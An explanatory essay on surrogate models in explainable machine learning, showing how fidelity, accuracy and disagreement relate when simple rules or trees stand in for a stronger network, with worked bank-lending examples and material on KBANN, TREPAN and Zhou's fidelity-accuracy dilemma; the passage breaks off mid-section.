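# Can an explanation be faithful to a simple surrogate and also account for a stronger model?

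## The student model, the surrogate and the three standards

Many of the most accurate machine-learning models are too large or complex for a person to read. A common remedy is to build a second, much simpler model, called the *surrogate*, and read that instead. It may be a short list of rules, a small decision tree or a linear formula. Researchers have extracted rules from neural networks for this purpose since the late 1980s. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) still lists surrogates among the common forms of explanation and warns that explanations produced after the fact can mislead.

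Suppose a bank uses a neural network to sort loan applicants into good and bad risks. The network is more accurate than a six-rule checklist, but nobody can read it, so the bank gives its staff and customers the checklist and presents it as the explanation of the network. *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, by Mues, Huysmans and colleagues, contains a checklist of this kind, derived from a neural network and based on a major Benelux lender's records of 3,123 applicants, with 33 facts about each. Five rules identify bad risks, and a default rule accepts everyone else.

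| Purpose | Term | Savings | Years as client | Owns property | Income | Sector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Over 12 months | Up to €12.40 | Up to 3 | | | | Bad |
| Cash | Over 12 months | Up to €12.40 | | No | | | Bad |
| Cash | | Up to €12.40 | Up to 3 | No | Over €719 | | Bad |
| Second-hand car | | Up to €12.40 | Up to 3 | No | Over €719 | | Bad |
| | | Up to €12.40 | | | | Sector C | Bad |
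| All other applicants | | | | | | | Good |

A clerk can check an applicant against this checklist in a minute. All five rejecting rules require savings of €12.40 or less, so an applicant with €13 in savings passes, regardless of the rest of the file. We cannot tell from the checklist whether the network also accepts that applicant.

The *student* is the stronger, harder-to-read model whose behaviour needs explaining. The name suits a model that learned from the surrogate's answers, but here it covers any stronger model, even one trained without the surrogate. For language models, the surrogate can itself be a network, called a *replacement model*, in which researchers have swapped some parts of the original for sparser, more readable approximations.

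### What agrees with what

Suppose the bank lends to 1,000 applicants regardless of either model's answer, waits, and sees who repays. The figures are invented.

| | Checklist right | Checklist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Network right** | 790 | 110 |
| **Network wrong** | 30 | 70 |

The checklist's predictions match the repayment record 820 times, an accuracy of 82%, and the network's match it 900 times, an accuracy of 90%. The difference of eight percentage points is the *accuracy gap*. The checklist's *fidelity* to the network is how often the two models give the same answer, regardless of whether the borrower repaid. Because there are only two possible answers, the models agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 860 cases. Fidelity is therefore 86%, and the models' *disagreement* is the remaining 14%.

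Each of those 140 disagreements is a *misdescription*, meaning that the explanation implies a different answer from the one the student gave. In 110 of them the student was right, so the bank is explaining a correct decision with rules that lead to an incorrect one. Some disagreement is unavoidable when one model is more accurate than the other.

People easily confuse these comparisons, partly because they all produce a percentage and a high percentage sounds good. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured all three on a data set of medical insurance costs. The models predict amounts of money, so the measure is R², the share of the variation in one set of numbers that another set accounts for, where 1 is perfect. A neural network scored 0.87 against the real costs. A linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs scored 0.92 against the network, which most people would call faithful,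 but only 0.67 against the real costs.

An ordinary linear regression, trained directly on the costs without the network, scored 0.78. The surrogate was faithful to the network but predicted worse than this regression. One way to express this is the *advantage recovered*, the share of a model's lead over a simple baseline that its explanation also achieves. The network led the regression by 0.09 and the surrogate trailed it by 0.11, so the advantage recovered was about minus 1.2.

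Fidelity can also stay the same while the accuracy ranking of the two models reverses, so the fidelity score alone doesn't show which model is more accurate. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices using districts in the middle 80% of the income range, then fitted a linear surrogate to it. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in that range and in the richest tenth of districts. The surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle range but 0.086 smaller in the richest tenth.

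Another link connects the explanation to the surrogate. A rejected applicant rarely receives the whole checklist. More likely, the letter cites only the rule the application triggered, which is low savings and employment in sector C. Because that rule is copied from the checklist, the letter can match the checklist perfectly. But if the network would have accepted the applicant, the letter gives reasons for a rejection the network would not have made, so an explanation can be fully faithful to a surrogate and still be false of the student.

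Writers often lose this link because they use "explanation" to mean the surrogate itself. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, deliberately uses the word in its usual technical sense of a separate model meant to replicate most of a black box's behaviour. Rudin argues that explanations in this sense must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make the original unnecessary.

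### The 1995 standards

The usual terms for grading a surrogate go back to *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995), which set out four criteria for judging rules taken from neural networks: fidelity, accuracy, comprehensibility and consistency. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, still called this the prevailing framework but objected that fidelity and accuracy serve different purposes.

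Zhou writes the first two as formulas. Let R(x) be the answer the rules give for case x, N(x) the network's answer and h(x) the true one. Then, over a set of test cases:

fidelity of the rules = 1 − Pr[R(x) ≠ N(x)]

accuracy of the rules = 1 − Pr[R(x) ≠ h(x)]

All four standards apply to the rules, so none of them measures the student's own accuracy, 1 − Pr[N(x) ≠ h(x)]. A researcher can report all the framework's scores without giving readers enough information to work out the accuracy gap.

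Comprehensibility is how easily a person can read and use the rules. Researchers mostly approximate it by size. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, gives the number of rules and the number of conditions in each as measures. The Benelux checklist is small by these measures, with 20 conditions spread over five rules plus the default, and it uses only seven of the 33 available facts. But size is a rough guide. A clerk working down the list has to test every rule before concluding that none applies, so Mues and colleagues redrew the same rules as a 14-column decision table and as a diagram with nine decision points. Both give the same answers as the list, so their accuracy and fidelity are identical, but they are quicker to use.

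Consistency has two meanings in the later literature. Zhou calls rules consistent if those extracted under different training sessions classify the test cases alike. Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, describes consistency as stability of the rules themselves when training conditions vary within reason, for instance when a different subset of the data is used for training. Rules can be consistent in Zhou's sense but not in Bewley's. For example, checklists extracted under two training sessions might reject the same people on different grounds, which would trouble anyone who had relied on those grounds.

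Fidelity and accuracy are both shares of a set of cases and depend on which cases are chosen, so a fidelity figure is hard to interpret without a description of its test cases. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small neural network on an artificial two-class problem and picked 50 points where the network was almost evenly split between the classes. Burger then fitted a simple logistic model as a surrogate for the network around each point. The average squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.109, about twice as large, close to the point being explained, which is where someone would want to use the surrogate.

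### How a surrogate and a student become tied

In the bank's case, the student network came first. An extraction method then fitted surrogate rules to match it, either by feeding the network cases and recording its outputs or by examining its internal units.

The order can also be reversed, with a student trained from a surrogate. Andrews and colleagues covered inserting knowledge into networks, extracting rules from them, and using networks to refine rules that people already had. In the early 1990s, Towell and Shavlik built a network from existing rules, trained it further on labelled examples, and then extracted a new set of rules from it.

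A surrogate that isn't built into a student can still shape it by acting as its *teacher*, the model whose answers serve as training labels. The bank could run its checklist over a hundred thousand old applications, record "good" or "bad" for each, and train a network on those labels. The student's *misfit* is its average error against the teacher's answers instead of the true ones. A student with zero misfit on every case would give the same answers as the checklist, including the wrong ones.

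A student trained from the surrogate is harder to explain than one whose surrogate is extracted afterwards. An extraction method fits the surrogate to the trained student's behaviour, and an engineer who finds too much disagreement can query the student again or allow more rules. A checklist written before the student existed was not fitted to it, because its writers were trying to judge loans correctly. If the student ends up more accurate than the checklist, it does so by departing from the checklist in cases where the checklist was wrong, and the checklist cannot describe those departures.

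The shared history also gives the checklist credibility that it may not deserve. "We built the network from these rules" describes only where the network started, though it sounds like a good reason to accept the rules as an account of the network. The bank could extract new rules from the finished network. Towell and Shavlik did this and found the extracted rules at least as good as the networks at classifying new examples. But the bank's extracted rules would be a new surrogate, and they would replace the original checklist as the explanation.

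### Answers and reasons

An explanation can also misdescribe the network by getting the answer right and the reason wrong. Suppose the network and the checklist both reject an applicant who works in sector C and has €5 in savings. The checklist's reasons are those two facts. But the network may have rejected the applicant because of the length of the loan, and would have done the same for someone in any other sector. This case still counts as a success under fidelity, because the two answers match.

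Rudin gives a case with more at stake. Models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again mostly use age and criminal history and do not use race explicitly. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, a surrogate could reproduce many of the predictions with a rule that a person will be arrested because they are black, which would be a false account of how the model made them. Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores from COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American parole and bail decisions, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may well not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history, and that the linear model could not show that it did.

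Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, distinguish external fidelity, which is agreement between the predictions of the surrogate and the original model, from internal fidelity, which is agreement between their decision processes. Internal fidelity is much harder to assess. A common approach is to rank the inputs by importance for each model and see how well the rankings correlate. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also describes comparing counterfactuals, the changes to a case that would flip each model's answer. If an extra €10 in savings would change the checklist's rejection to an acceptance but not the network's, the two models had different reasons for rejecting the applicant.

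Large models can also give the same answer for different reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families to find out when an open model can stand in for a closed one. None of these models is as simple as a checklist, but the same test applies. The researchers gave each model the same reading-comprehension questions and recorded how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. Then they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much that preference changed. Across all pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the preferences and 0.45 for the changes. Models that favoured the same answer often depended on different sentences. However, some of the agreement on answers arose because both models were right, and among questions that both answered correctly,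 the correlation was higher for the changes than for the preferences.

For the bank, this means at least 140 misdescriptions in 1,000, because the explanations may also give the wrong reason in an unknown number of the 860 cases of agreement.

### The question

Some of these problems disappear if the student is not meaningfully more accurate than a simple model. Rudin argues that this is common with structured data that has meaningful features, the kind banks and courts hold, and reports that COMPAS predicts rearrest no better than a three-rule list based on little more than age and past crimes. In such a case, it is sensible to replace the black box with the list. The problems remain when the student is more accurate and people intend to keep using it.

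Suppose a student is more accurate than a surrogate, and an explanation matches the surrogate exactly. On what share of cases, and on which ones, must the explanation imply an answer the student does not give? When the answers match, how often is the stated reason still wrong? Can a different explanation that a person can still read lower both shares while staying faithful to the surrogate?

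## How rules are extracted from a network, and for what purpose

Researchers can extract rules by examining a network's internal units or by recording its answers, and a group at the University of Wisconsin developed a method of each kind in the 1990s. The group's work on examining units also provides an early case of a network that started from readable rules, came to outperform them, and was then matched by newly extracted rules.

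### Turning hand-written rules into a network

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, worked on two problems from molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA just ahead of a gene, where a protein attaches to start the gene's expression. Each example is a run of 57 DNA letters (A, G, T or C), classified as a promoter or not.

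The starting rules came from the biological literature. They require a promoter to have two contact regions, about 35 and 10 letters before the start of the gene, and the right twist in the DNA, called its conformation. Each of these three features has four alternative patterns, and a sequence must match every letter named in at least one pattern for each feature.

A program named KBANN, short for knowledge-based artificial neural networks, turns rules like these into a network. Each conclusion in the rules becomes a unit, and each condition becomes a weighted link into that unit. The unit adds up the weights of the links whose conditions hold, subtracts a threshold called the bias, and converts the result into an activation between 0 and 1:

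activation = 1 / (1 + e^−(total weight − bias))

In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik give a weight of 4 to each condition in a rule that must hold and −4 to each condition that must not. If P conditions must hold, the bias is 4 × (P − ½). For example, the rule "A if B, C and D, but not E" has a bias of 10. When B, C and D hold and E does not, the total weight is 12, which exceeds the bias by 2 and gives an activation of 0.88. If any one condition fails, the total drops to 8 and the activation to 0.12. When several rules lead to the same conclusion, the bias is 2, so any one of them is enough.

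KBANN then adds links for parts of the DNA that do not appear in the rules, gives these links a weight of zero, and shifts all the weights by tiny random amounts. At this stage the network gives the same answer as the rules in every case, so the rules are a surrogate with 100% fidelity.

Training changes that, because the standard procedure, backpropagation, gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on labelled examples without requiring it to keep following the rules. Towell and Shavlik also tried penalizing departures from the original weights, which makes the trained network easier to interpret, but they left this penalty out of the experiments they reported.

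### How far the network outgrew its rules

The hand-written promoter rules scored 50% because they rejected all 106 sequences in the data set, 53 of which were promoters. The other problem was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out superfluous DNA while making a protein. Each example is one of two kinds of boundary, or neither. The hand-written rules got 61% right, again mostly by classifying examples as "neither". They recognised 40% of one kind of boundary and 3% of the other.

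The trained networks did far better. *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* (Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier, 1990) lists 4 errors in 106 sequences for KBANN, with each sequence tested on a network trained on the other 105. An ordinary neural network made 8 errors in the same test and a decision tree made 19. For splice junctions, *Molecular Biology (Splice-junction Gene Sequences)* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 1991) reports KBANN error rates of 4.62% on sequences with no boundary and 7.56% and 8.47% on the two kinds of boundary. About half the sequences have no boundary and the rest are split evenly between the two kinds, so the network was right about 94% of the time.

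The rules that went into the promoter network described it perfectly before training but badly afterwards. The rules reject every sequence, whereas the trained network made only four errors, so it must have accepted at least 49 of the 53 real promoters. The rules therefore misdescribe the trained network on at least 46% of the sequences.

However, much of this gap came from reading the rules too strictly. In *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, Ortega relaxed them without any training, by dropping the conformation requirement, which has weak biological support, and counting each remaining pattern as present even if a few of its letters didn't match.

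| Letters that may fail to match in each pattern | Promoters missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 | 0 | 53.8% |
| 1 | 28 | 0 | 73.6% |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 93.4% |
| 3 | 0 | 16 | 84.9% |
| 4 | 0 | 44 | 58.5% |

With two mismatches allowed, the old rules came close to the trained network. Ortega picked the best row after seeing all 106 answers, which makes the result look better, but choosing the number of mismatches from 85 examples and testing on the other 21 still gave 92.5%. The result also involves some hindsight, because earlier KBANN experiments were part of the reason for dropping conformation and loosening the match. Still, it shows that an accuracy gap can depend on how strictly people apply a surrogate as well as on what the surrogate contains.

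It also fits what KBANN networks are good at, since training can weaken an irrelevant condition more easily than it can find a missing one. *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1992) describes experiments in which Towell deliberately damaged a set of starting rules. Adding irrelevant conditions did little harm until the rules were about 50% longer, and up to that point the network built from them still beat an ordinary network that started without rules. Deleting conditions was worse, and the advantage disappeared once about a quarter of them were gone.

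The starting rules can also limit a network's performance. When Towell and Shavlik trained on the largest available set of splice-junction examples, KBANN ended about two percentage points behind an ordinary network. One explanation they offer is that the rules kept KBANN from reaching a very different solution.

### Reading new rules off the weights

To get readable rules back, Towell and Shavlik look for conditions of the form "at least M of these N things are true", known as M-of-N rules. A plain list of rules can express the same thing but needs many more entries. Shavlik gives a small example, a unit Z with a bias of 11 and seven inputs. Links from A, C and F have weights close to 6, and links from B, D, E and G have weights close to 1. The method has six steps:

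1. Group links with similar weights. Here there are two groups.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight, which is 6.1 for A, C and F and 1.1 for the others.
3. Remove groups that cannot affect whether the unit switches on. If at most one of A, C and F is true, the total cannot exceed 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5, which is below the bias. If two are true, the total is at least 12.2, which is above it. B, D, E and G make no difference either way, so they go.
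4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the biases, because the earlier steps may have changed when units switch on.
5. Write each unit as a rule with weights and a threshold: Z holds if 6.1 times the number of true conditions among A, C and F exceeds the bias.
6. Simplify where possible: Z holds if at least two of A, C and F are true.

Arithmetic alone is rarely enough for the third step. When it isn't, the program runs through the training examples and removes any group whose absence never switches a unit on or off. Because this test covers only the training examples, a removed group could still matter for a new case.

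The method also assumes that each unit is either fully on or fully off, which is easy to arrange by making the activation curve steeper. It further assumes that training has not changed what a unit stands for, because each extracted rule takes its name from the original rules. Towell and Shavlik found meanings "usually quite stable" in the networks they examined. They warn, though, that if a network lacks a term required for its task, training will change the meaning of an existing one to compensate. A rule headed "minus-35 region" would then describe something else, and measuring its fidelity and accuracy would not reveal the problem.

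The new promoter rules show that training removed the conformation requirement and replaced exact matches with partial ones. For instance, one rule accepts the region near position −35 if any three of five named letters are in place. Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky" but much easier to follow than the network's 3,000 links.

### Why the new rules matched or beat the network

Towell and Shavlik tested the extracted rules with ten-fold cross-validation, repeated ten times. On promoters, the rules were significantly more accurate than rules from four other methods, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from the network's. On splice junctions, they were slightly more accurate than the network, but again the difference was not significant.

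Fidelity was also high, at 99% on promoters and 93% on splice junctions, but these figures come from training examples and hide a large difference.

| Agreement between extracted rules and network | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| All training examples | 99% | 93% |
| Where the network was right | 98% | 95% |
| Where the network was wrong | 10% | 31% |

(The overall promoter figure should lie between the two below it, so at least one of these figures is probably slightly off.) There are only two possible answers for a promoter, so when the network is wrong and the rules disagree with it, the rules must be right. The extracted rules therefore corrected about nine in ten of the network's mistakes on promoters in the training data. The network can have made only a few such mistakes, because the rules agreed with it 99% of the time overall.

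Towell (1991), in *Symbolic Knowledge and Neural Networks*, was surprised that rules extracted from a network were often more accurate than the network on new examples. The likely reason is overfitting, where a network picks up accidental patterns in its training examples that don't hold elsewhere. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, report that in early tests the rules significantly outperformed their networks on both problems. When they changed the training to reduce overfitting, the networks improved, the rules stayed about the same, and the difference was no longer significant.

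Artificial problems allowed a cleaner test because the correct rules were known. Towell and Shavlik built networks from slightly corrupted versions of those rules, then counted how many training examples the networks and the rules extracted from them each needed to get every case right. The extracted rules needed fewer in all but one setting. When the rules succeeded first, the network was perfect on its training examples but made mistakes on other cases, because many weak links that extraction had removed from the rules still added up to a false signal in the network.

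Leaving out the weak links helps someone who wants a good classifier, but it omits part of what someone needs to know to predict what the network will do. Towell and Shavlik attribute most differences between the rules and the network to the combined effect of these omitted links. They see no way to control what kinds of difference will arise, short of copying each unit with all its links.

### TREPAN: growing a tree by querying the network

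M-of-N extraction needs weights that fall into a few groups, so it works only on networks that began as rules. It would not work on an ordinary bank's credit network. Craven and Shavlik's 1996 paper, *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoids this limitation with TREPAN, a program that queries the network and grows a decision tree to imitate its answers, without examining the network's internals.

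TREPAN first replaces the true answers in the training data with the network's own. It then starts from a tree with a single node and keeps splitting nodes. To choose which node to split next, it scores each one by

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity covers those cases only. Suppose 20% of loan applicants arrive at one node, where agreement is 70%, and 5% arrive at another, where agreement is 50%. The scores are 0.06 and 0.025, so TREPAN splits the busier node first, although agreement there is better.

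An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data because each split divides the remaining examples. TREPAN can generate more examples and use the network to label them. It draws each feature's value at random, according to how often the values occur in the training data, and ensures that each example satisfies the conditions that lead to the node. In the reported experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 real or generated examples before every split. To build a split, it takes the best single test and then tries adding conditions to it, which gives an M-of-N test. A branch ends when there is high confidence that nearly all examples reaching it get the same answer from the network, and the whole tree stops growing at a size limit, which was 15 internal nodes.

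One weakness of TREPAN is that it draws each feature separately, so a generated applicant could be 19 years old and have been a client for thirty years. The network will still classify such an applicant, and the tree may use some of its few nodes reproducing classifications that never matter. The published fidelity figures avoid this problem because they were measured on real examples held out of training.

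Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from the data. The table also gives the advantage recovered, with C4.5 as the baseline.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Advantage recovered | Internal nodes, TREPAN / C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 0.80 | 11.8 / 17.5 |
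| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 0.52 | 9.2 / 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 0.29 | 10.0 / 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 0.53 | 11.2 / 20.1 |

The promoter set here has 468 examples and is harder than the set of 106 sequences above. On all four tasks, the tree trained to imitate the network was more accurate than the tree trained on the true answers, and the difference was significant on every task except promoters. The trees were also small, with about 21 to 36 conditions in total. So for these problems, training a network was a useful step toward a good readable model, even for someone who planned to discard the network.

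The trees are less impressive as descriptions of the network. The promoter tree gave a different answer from the network on one case in seven. Trees with higher fidelity also don't reliably recover more of the network's lead over C4.5. On protein-coding DNA, the tree agreed with the network 92.4% of the time but recovered less than a third of the lead. On promoters, agreement was lower, but the tree recovered about half. Both networks were only a few points ahead of C4.5, so how much of the lead a tree recovers depends on a small number of cases, while fidelity counts every case equally.

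Researchers still extract surrogates from a network's answers alone, as Eshbaugh did in 2025 with the insurance-cost formula, whose fidelity was 0.92.

### Zhou's fidelity-accuracy dilemma

Both Wisconsin methods aimed for rules that were accurate and faithful to the network. Zhou argued in 2004 that these aims can conflict and that researchers had failed to notice. Zhou's formulas measure fidelity by comparing the rules' answer R(x) with the network's answer N(x), and accuracy by comparing R(x) with the true answer h(x).

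Now suppose we add a test case, t, on which the network is wrong, so that N(t) ≠ h(t), and that we can change the rules for t. R(t) can't equal both N(t) and h(t), so matching the network lowers accuracy and matching h(t) lowers fidelity.

The bank's checklist agreed with the network on 860 of 1,000 applicants and was right about 820. The network then accepts a new applicant who never repays the loan. If the checklist also accepts, its fidelity rises to 86.01% and its accuracy drops to 81.92%. If it rejects, its accuracy rises to 82.02% and its fidelity drops to 85.91%. The same conflict arises every time the network makes a mistake. Rules with 100% fidelity have to repeat all the network's mistakes, so their accuracy is exactly the network's. If the rules had been more accurate than the network, as the M-of-N rules sometimes were, raising their fidelity to 100% would make them less accurate.

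Zhou had met the problem in an extraction algorithm published with Jiang and Chen in 2003. One configuration of the algorithm gave rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, and the other gave rules with moderate fidelity and high accuracy. The three did not settle which a user should prefer.

Zhou's answer depends on why someone wants the rules. In rule extraction *using* neural networks, the goal is an accurate model that people can read, and the network is only a tool. Zhou would therefore drop fidelity from the four standards of 1995 and keep accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. In rule extraction *for* neural networks, the goal is to understand the network itself, so Zhou would drop accuracy and keep the other three. Rules that are more accurate than the network are unwelcome here because they do not show how it behaves. The splice-junction rules, which were more accurate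 than their network, would therefore count as a small success only for the first purpose, and as a small failure for understanding the network.

Zhou considered building accurate, readable models the main purpose of rule extraction and understanding the network a secondary one. Zhou reasoned that people use a network because it is more accurate than the alternatives on some problem, and that readable rules help them get more out of that accuracy. This ranking makes sense if the rules can replace the network. When the network stays in use and the rules only explain it, as at the bank, understanding the network becomes the main purpose.

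The dilemma also matters less when the network is more accurate. Wherever the network is right, matching the network and matching the truth are the same thing, so fidelity and accuracy can differ by no more than the network's error rate. TREPAN's heart-disease tree had 94.1% fidelity and 81.8% accuracy, a difference of 12.3 points that was possible only because the network was wrong 15.5% of the time. With a student that is right on 99% of cases, the two scores can differ by at most one point, and choosing between them hardly matters. Zhou suspected that the dilemma also depends on the amount of training data and the complexity of the task and the network, but left that for later work.

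### When the student is right and the rules are wrong

Zhou's conflict arises on cases the network gets wrong, but a student that is stronger than its surrogate creates a different conflict on cases the student gets right.

At the bank, Zhou's dilemma concerns the 100 applicants on whom the network was wrong. The checklist repeated the network's error on 70 of them, which made it faithful but inaccurate, and was right about the other 30, which made it accurate but unfaithful. On another 110 applicants, the network was right and the checklist was wrong, so correcting the checklist there would improve both its accuracy and its faithfulness to the network.

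Such a rule might be left uncorrected for two reasons. Covering all 110 cases might take far more rules than a clerk can use, in which case both fidelity and accuracy conflict with comprehensibility. The checklist may also be fixed, because it is the bank's published lending policy or the set of rules from which engineers built the network. An explanation that has to follow the checklist exactly must then misdescribe the network in all 110 cases. Zhou's framework does not cover this conflict between fidelity to the surrogate and fidelity to the network, because it assumes that fidelity means fidelity to the network and that the rules can be modified.

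In TREPAN's promoter experiment, the tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of cases, and the network was 3.0 points more accurate. Because there were only two possible answers, one of the models must have been right whenever they disagreed. The network was therefore right and the tree wrong on 8.65% of cases, and the reverse was true on 5.65%. Most of the answers the tree misdescribed were therefore ones the network got right. But the network was wrong on 9.4% of all cases, and the tree disagreed with it on more than half of those, so someone using the tree to find the network's weak points would miss most of them.

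Zhou's advice still helps in choosing a score for these cases. A letter explaining the network's decision to an applicant belongs to extraction *for* the network, so the bank should grade the checklist on its fidelity to the network and ignore how often it predicts repayment correctly. But ignoring accuracy does not correct the 110 wrong explanations, and the bank would have to replace the old rules to do that.

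### Surrogates that act

So far, the cases have been the same whichever model judged them. When the student is an agent, a program that repeatedly acts and responds to the results, the cases it meets depend on its earlier actions. Bewley argued in 2020 that Zhou's dilemma applies even more strongly to agents.

Suppose a decision tree is trained to imitate a neural network that drives a car. If the tree then drives the car and steers slightly differently at one moment, the car is in a slightly different position at the next. The network might never have reached that situation, so the tree may have little training data for it. Further differences follow, and the car moves further from the path it would have taken under the network, a problem known as covariate shift. This can happen even when agreement is very high, since a tree that matches the network on 99.9% of decisions and makes ten decisions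 a second will disagree with it about once every 100 seconds.

Bewley gives an example from earlier joint work on driving programs. The largest trees matched the program they imitated on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good as the largest ones at avoiding crashes when they drove the car. Similarly, when a tree imitated a program playing a Mario game, its score levelled off about 30% below the program's as the tree grew, and a final doubling in size brought no improvement.

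Accuracy has no direct counterpart here, because there is usually no single correct action. Bewley replaces it with the total reward an agent can expect to collect. Reward is a poor measure of fidelity, since two agents can earn the same amount by behaving in completely different ways. Fidelity can be measured in several ways, depending on whether we compare the models in the situations the student gets into, the ones the surrogate gets into when it acts, or a selection that someone considers important. A surrogate can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

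Bewley, like Zhou, concludes that researchers should decide whether they want a readable agent or an account of an unreadable one, and stick to that choice. A readable agent has to perform well when it acts, whether or not it resembles the original. The natural test of an account is whether it agrees with the original in the situations the original meets. Putting the surrogate in control is irrelevant to that test, and Bewley compares it to sending sports-analytics software onto the pitch to win a football match. The account should also show where it is uncertain.

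Confusing the two purposes can undermine even a formal proof. Bewley discusses a method that trains a tree on the situations the tree itself gets into, which makes it a better agent. The method's developers then analysed the tree to prove that the original agent was stable and robust. But the original agent may spend its time in other situations, where nobody has checked that the tree behaves the same way, so a proof about the tree may not hold for it.

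## How much an accuracy gap forces the two models to disagree

A student can be more accurate than its surrogate only if the two give different answers in some cases. If we know both models' accuracy on the same cases, we can calculate the smallest and largest share of those cases on which they could disagree, without examining either model.

### Four kinds of case

Suppose a second lender tests a network and a checklist on 1,000 past applicants. The network gets 920 of them right and the checklist gets 850 right. Each applicant belongs in one of four cells, depending on whether each model is right, and these invented numbers are one way to fill them.

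| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Student right** | a = 830 | b = 90 |
| **Student wrong** | c = 20 | d = 60 |

The student is right in cells a and b, and the surrogate in cells a and c, so cell a cancels when we subtract:

accuracy gap = (a + b) − (a + c) = b − c

Whenever exactly one model is right, the two answers must differ. Disagreement therefore includes all of b and all of c:

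disagreement ≥ b + c ≥ b − c = accuracy gap

The second step holds because c cannot be negative, so disagreement is never smaller than the accuracy gap. Here the gap is seven percentage points, so an explanation that follows the checklist exactly must misdescribe the network for at least 70 applicants. Because b equals the gap plus c, the network was right about at least 70 of the misdescribed applicants.

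In a yes/no task, two models that are both wrong give the same answer, so they disagree only when exactly one of them is right. The number of disagreements is therefore b + c, which is 110 cases here, or 11%. This equals the gap plus 2c, because at a fixed gap, each case that only the surrogate gets right must be matched by an extra case that only the student gets right.

The error rates also limit how often two models can disagree. As *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) points out, at least one model is wrong whenever they disagree, so disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. The lender's network is wrong 8% of the time and its checklist 15%, so they disagree on at most 23% of applicants. Based on accuracy alone, the disagreement could be anywhere from 7% to 23%, depending on how much the two models' mistakes overlap.

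| How the mistakes overlap | Both right | Only student right | Only surrogate right | Both wrong | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate repeats all the student's mistakes | 850 | 70 | 0 | 80 | 7% |
| The example above | 830 | 90 | 20 | 60 | 11% |
| Mistakes are unrelated | 782 | 138 | 68 | 12 | 20.6% |
| No mistakes in common | 770 | 150 | 80 | 0 | 23% |

The same arithmetic applies when engineers replace an old model with a new one. In *Launch and Iterate*, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016) call the disagreement between the two versions churn. If the old version is 90% accurate and the new one 91%, churn can be as low as 1% or as high as 19%. They call the changes that cancel each other out "unnecessary churn". To reduce it, they train the new model partly towards the old model's answers where those were right. The same approach could make a student disagree with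 its surrogate less often, but they found that lower churn often came with some loss of accuracy.

Even a much weaker model usually gets some cases right that a stronger one gets wrong, so the two usually disagree on more cases than the accuracy gap requires. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested language models on multiple-choice questions. The best model was right on 90.5%, but at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4%. So on at least 7.9% of the questions, the best model was wrong and a weaker one was right. Those correct answers came from many models, so any one weaker model would account for only some of them.

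### Reading the bounds in both directions

Disagreement is easier to measure than accuracy because it doesn't require the true answers. A bank can run both models on this month's applicants and count how often they disagree, years before it knows who repays. If the models disagree on 3% of the applicants, their accuracies on all of this month's applicants can differ by at most three percentage points.

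To find out which model is better, the bank needs outcomes only for the applicants on whom the models disagree, since on the rest they are either both right or both wrong. Cormier and colleagues calculated how many of these outcomes are needed to show that the 91% model is better than the 90% model. If the better model is right in every disagreement, ten are enough. If churn is 19%, the better model has only a 10 in 19 chance of being right in each disagreement, and almost 1,000 are needed.

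High fidelity guarantees similar accuracy, but the reverse inference is a mistake. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) describes a program that extracts logical rules from neural networks. Its best rules were 94% accurate, the networks were over 95% accurate, and the paper presents the rules' accuracy as demonstrating high fidelity. But with error rates of 6% and just under 5%, the rules and the networks could disagree on anywhere from about 1% to 11% of cases. Comparing their answers directly, as Zhou's formula for fidelity requires, would have shown how often they disagree.

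### More than two possible answers

If a lender sorts applicants into several risk grades, both models can be wrong in different ways. These cases also count as disagreements, so we have to add part of cell d:

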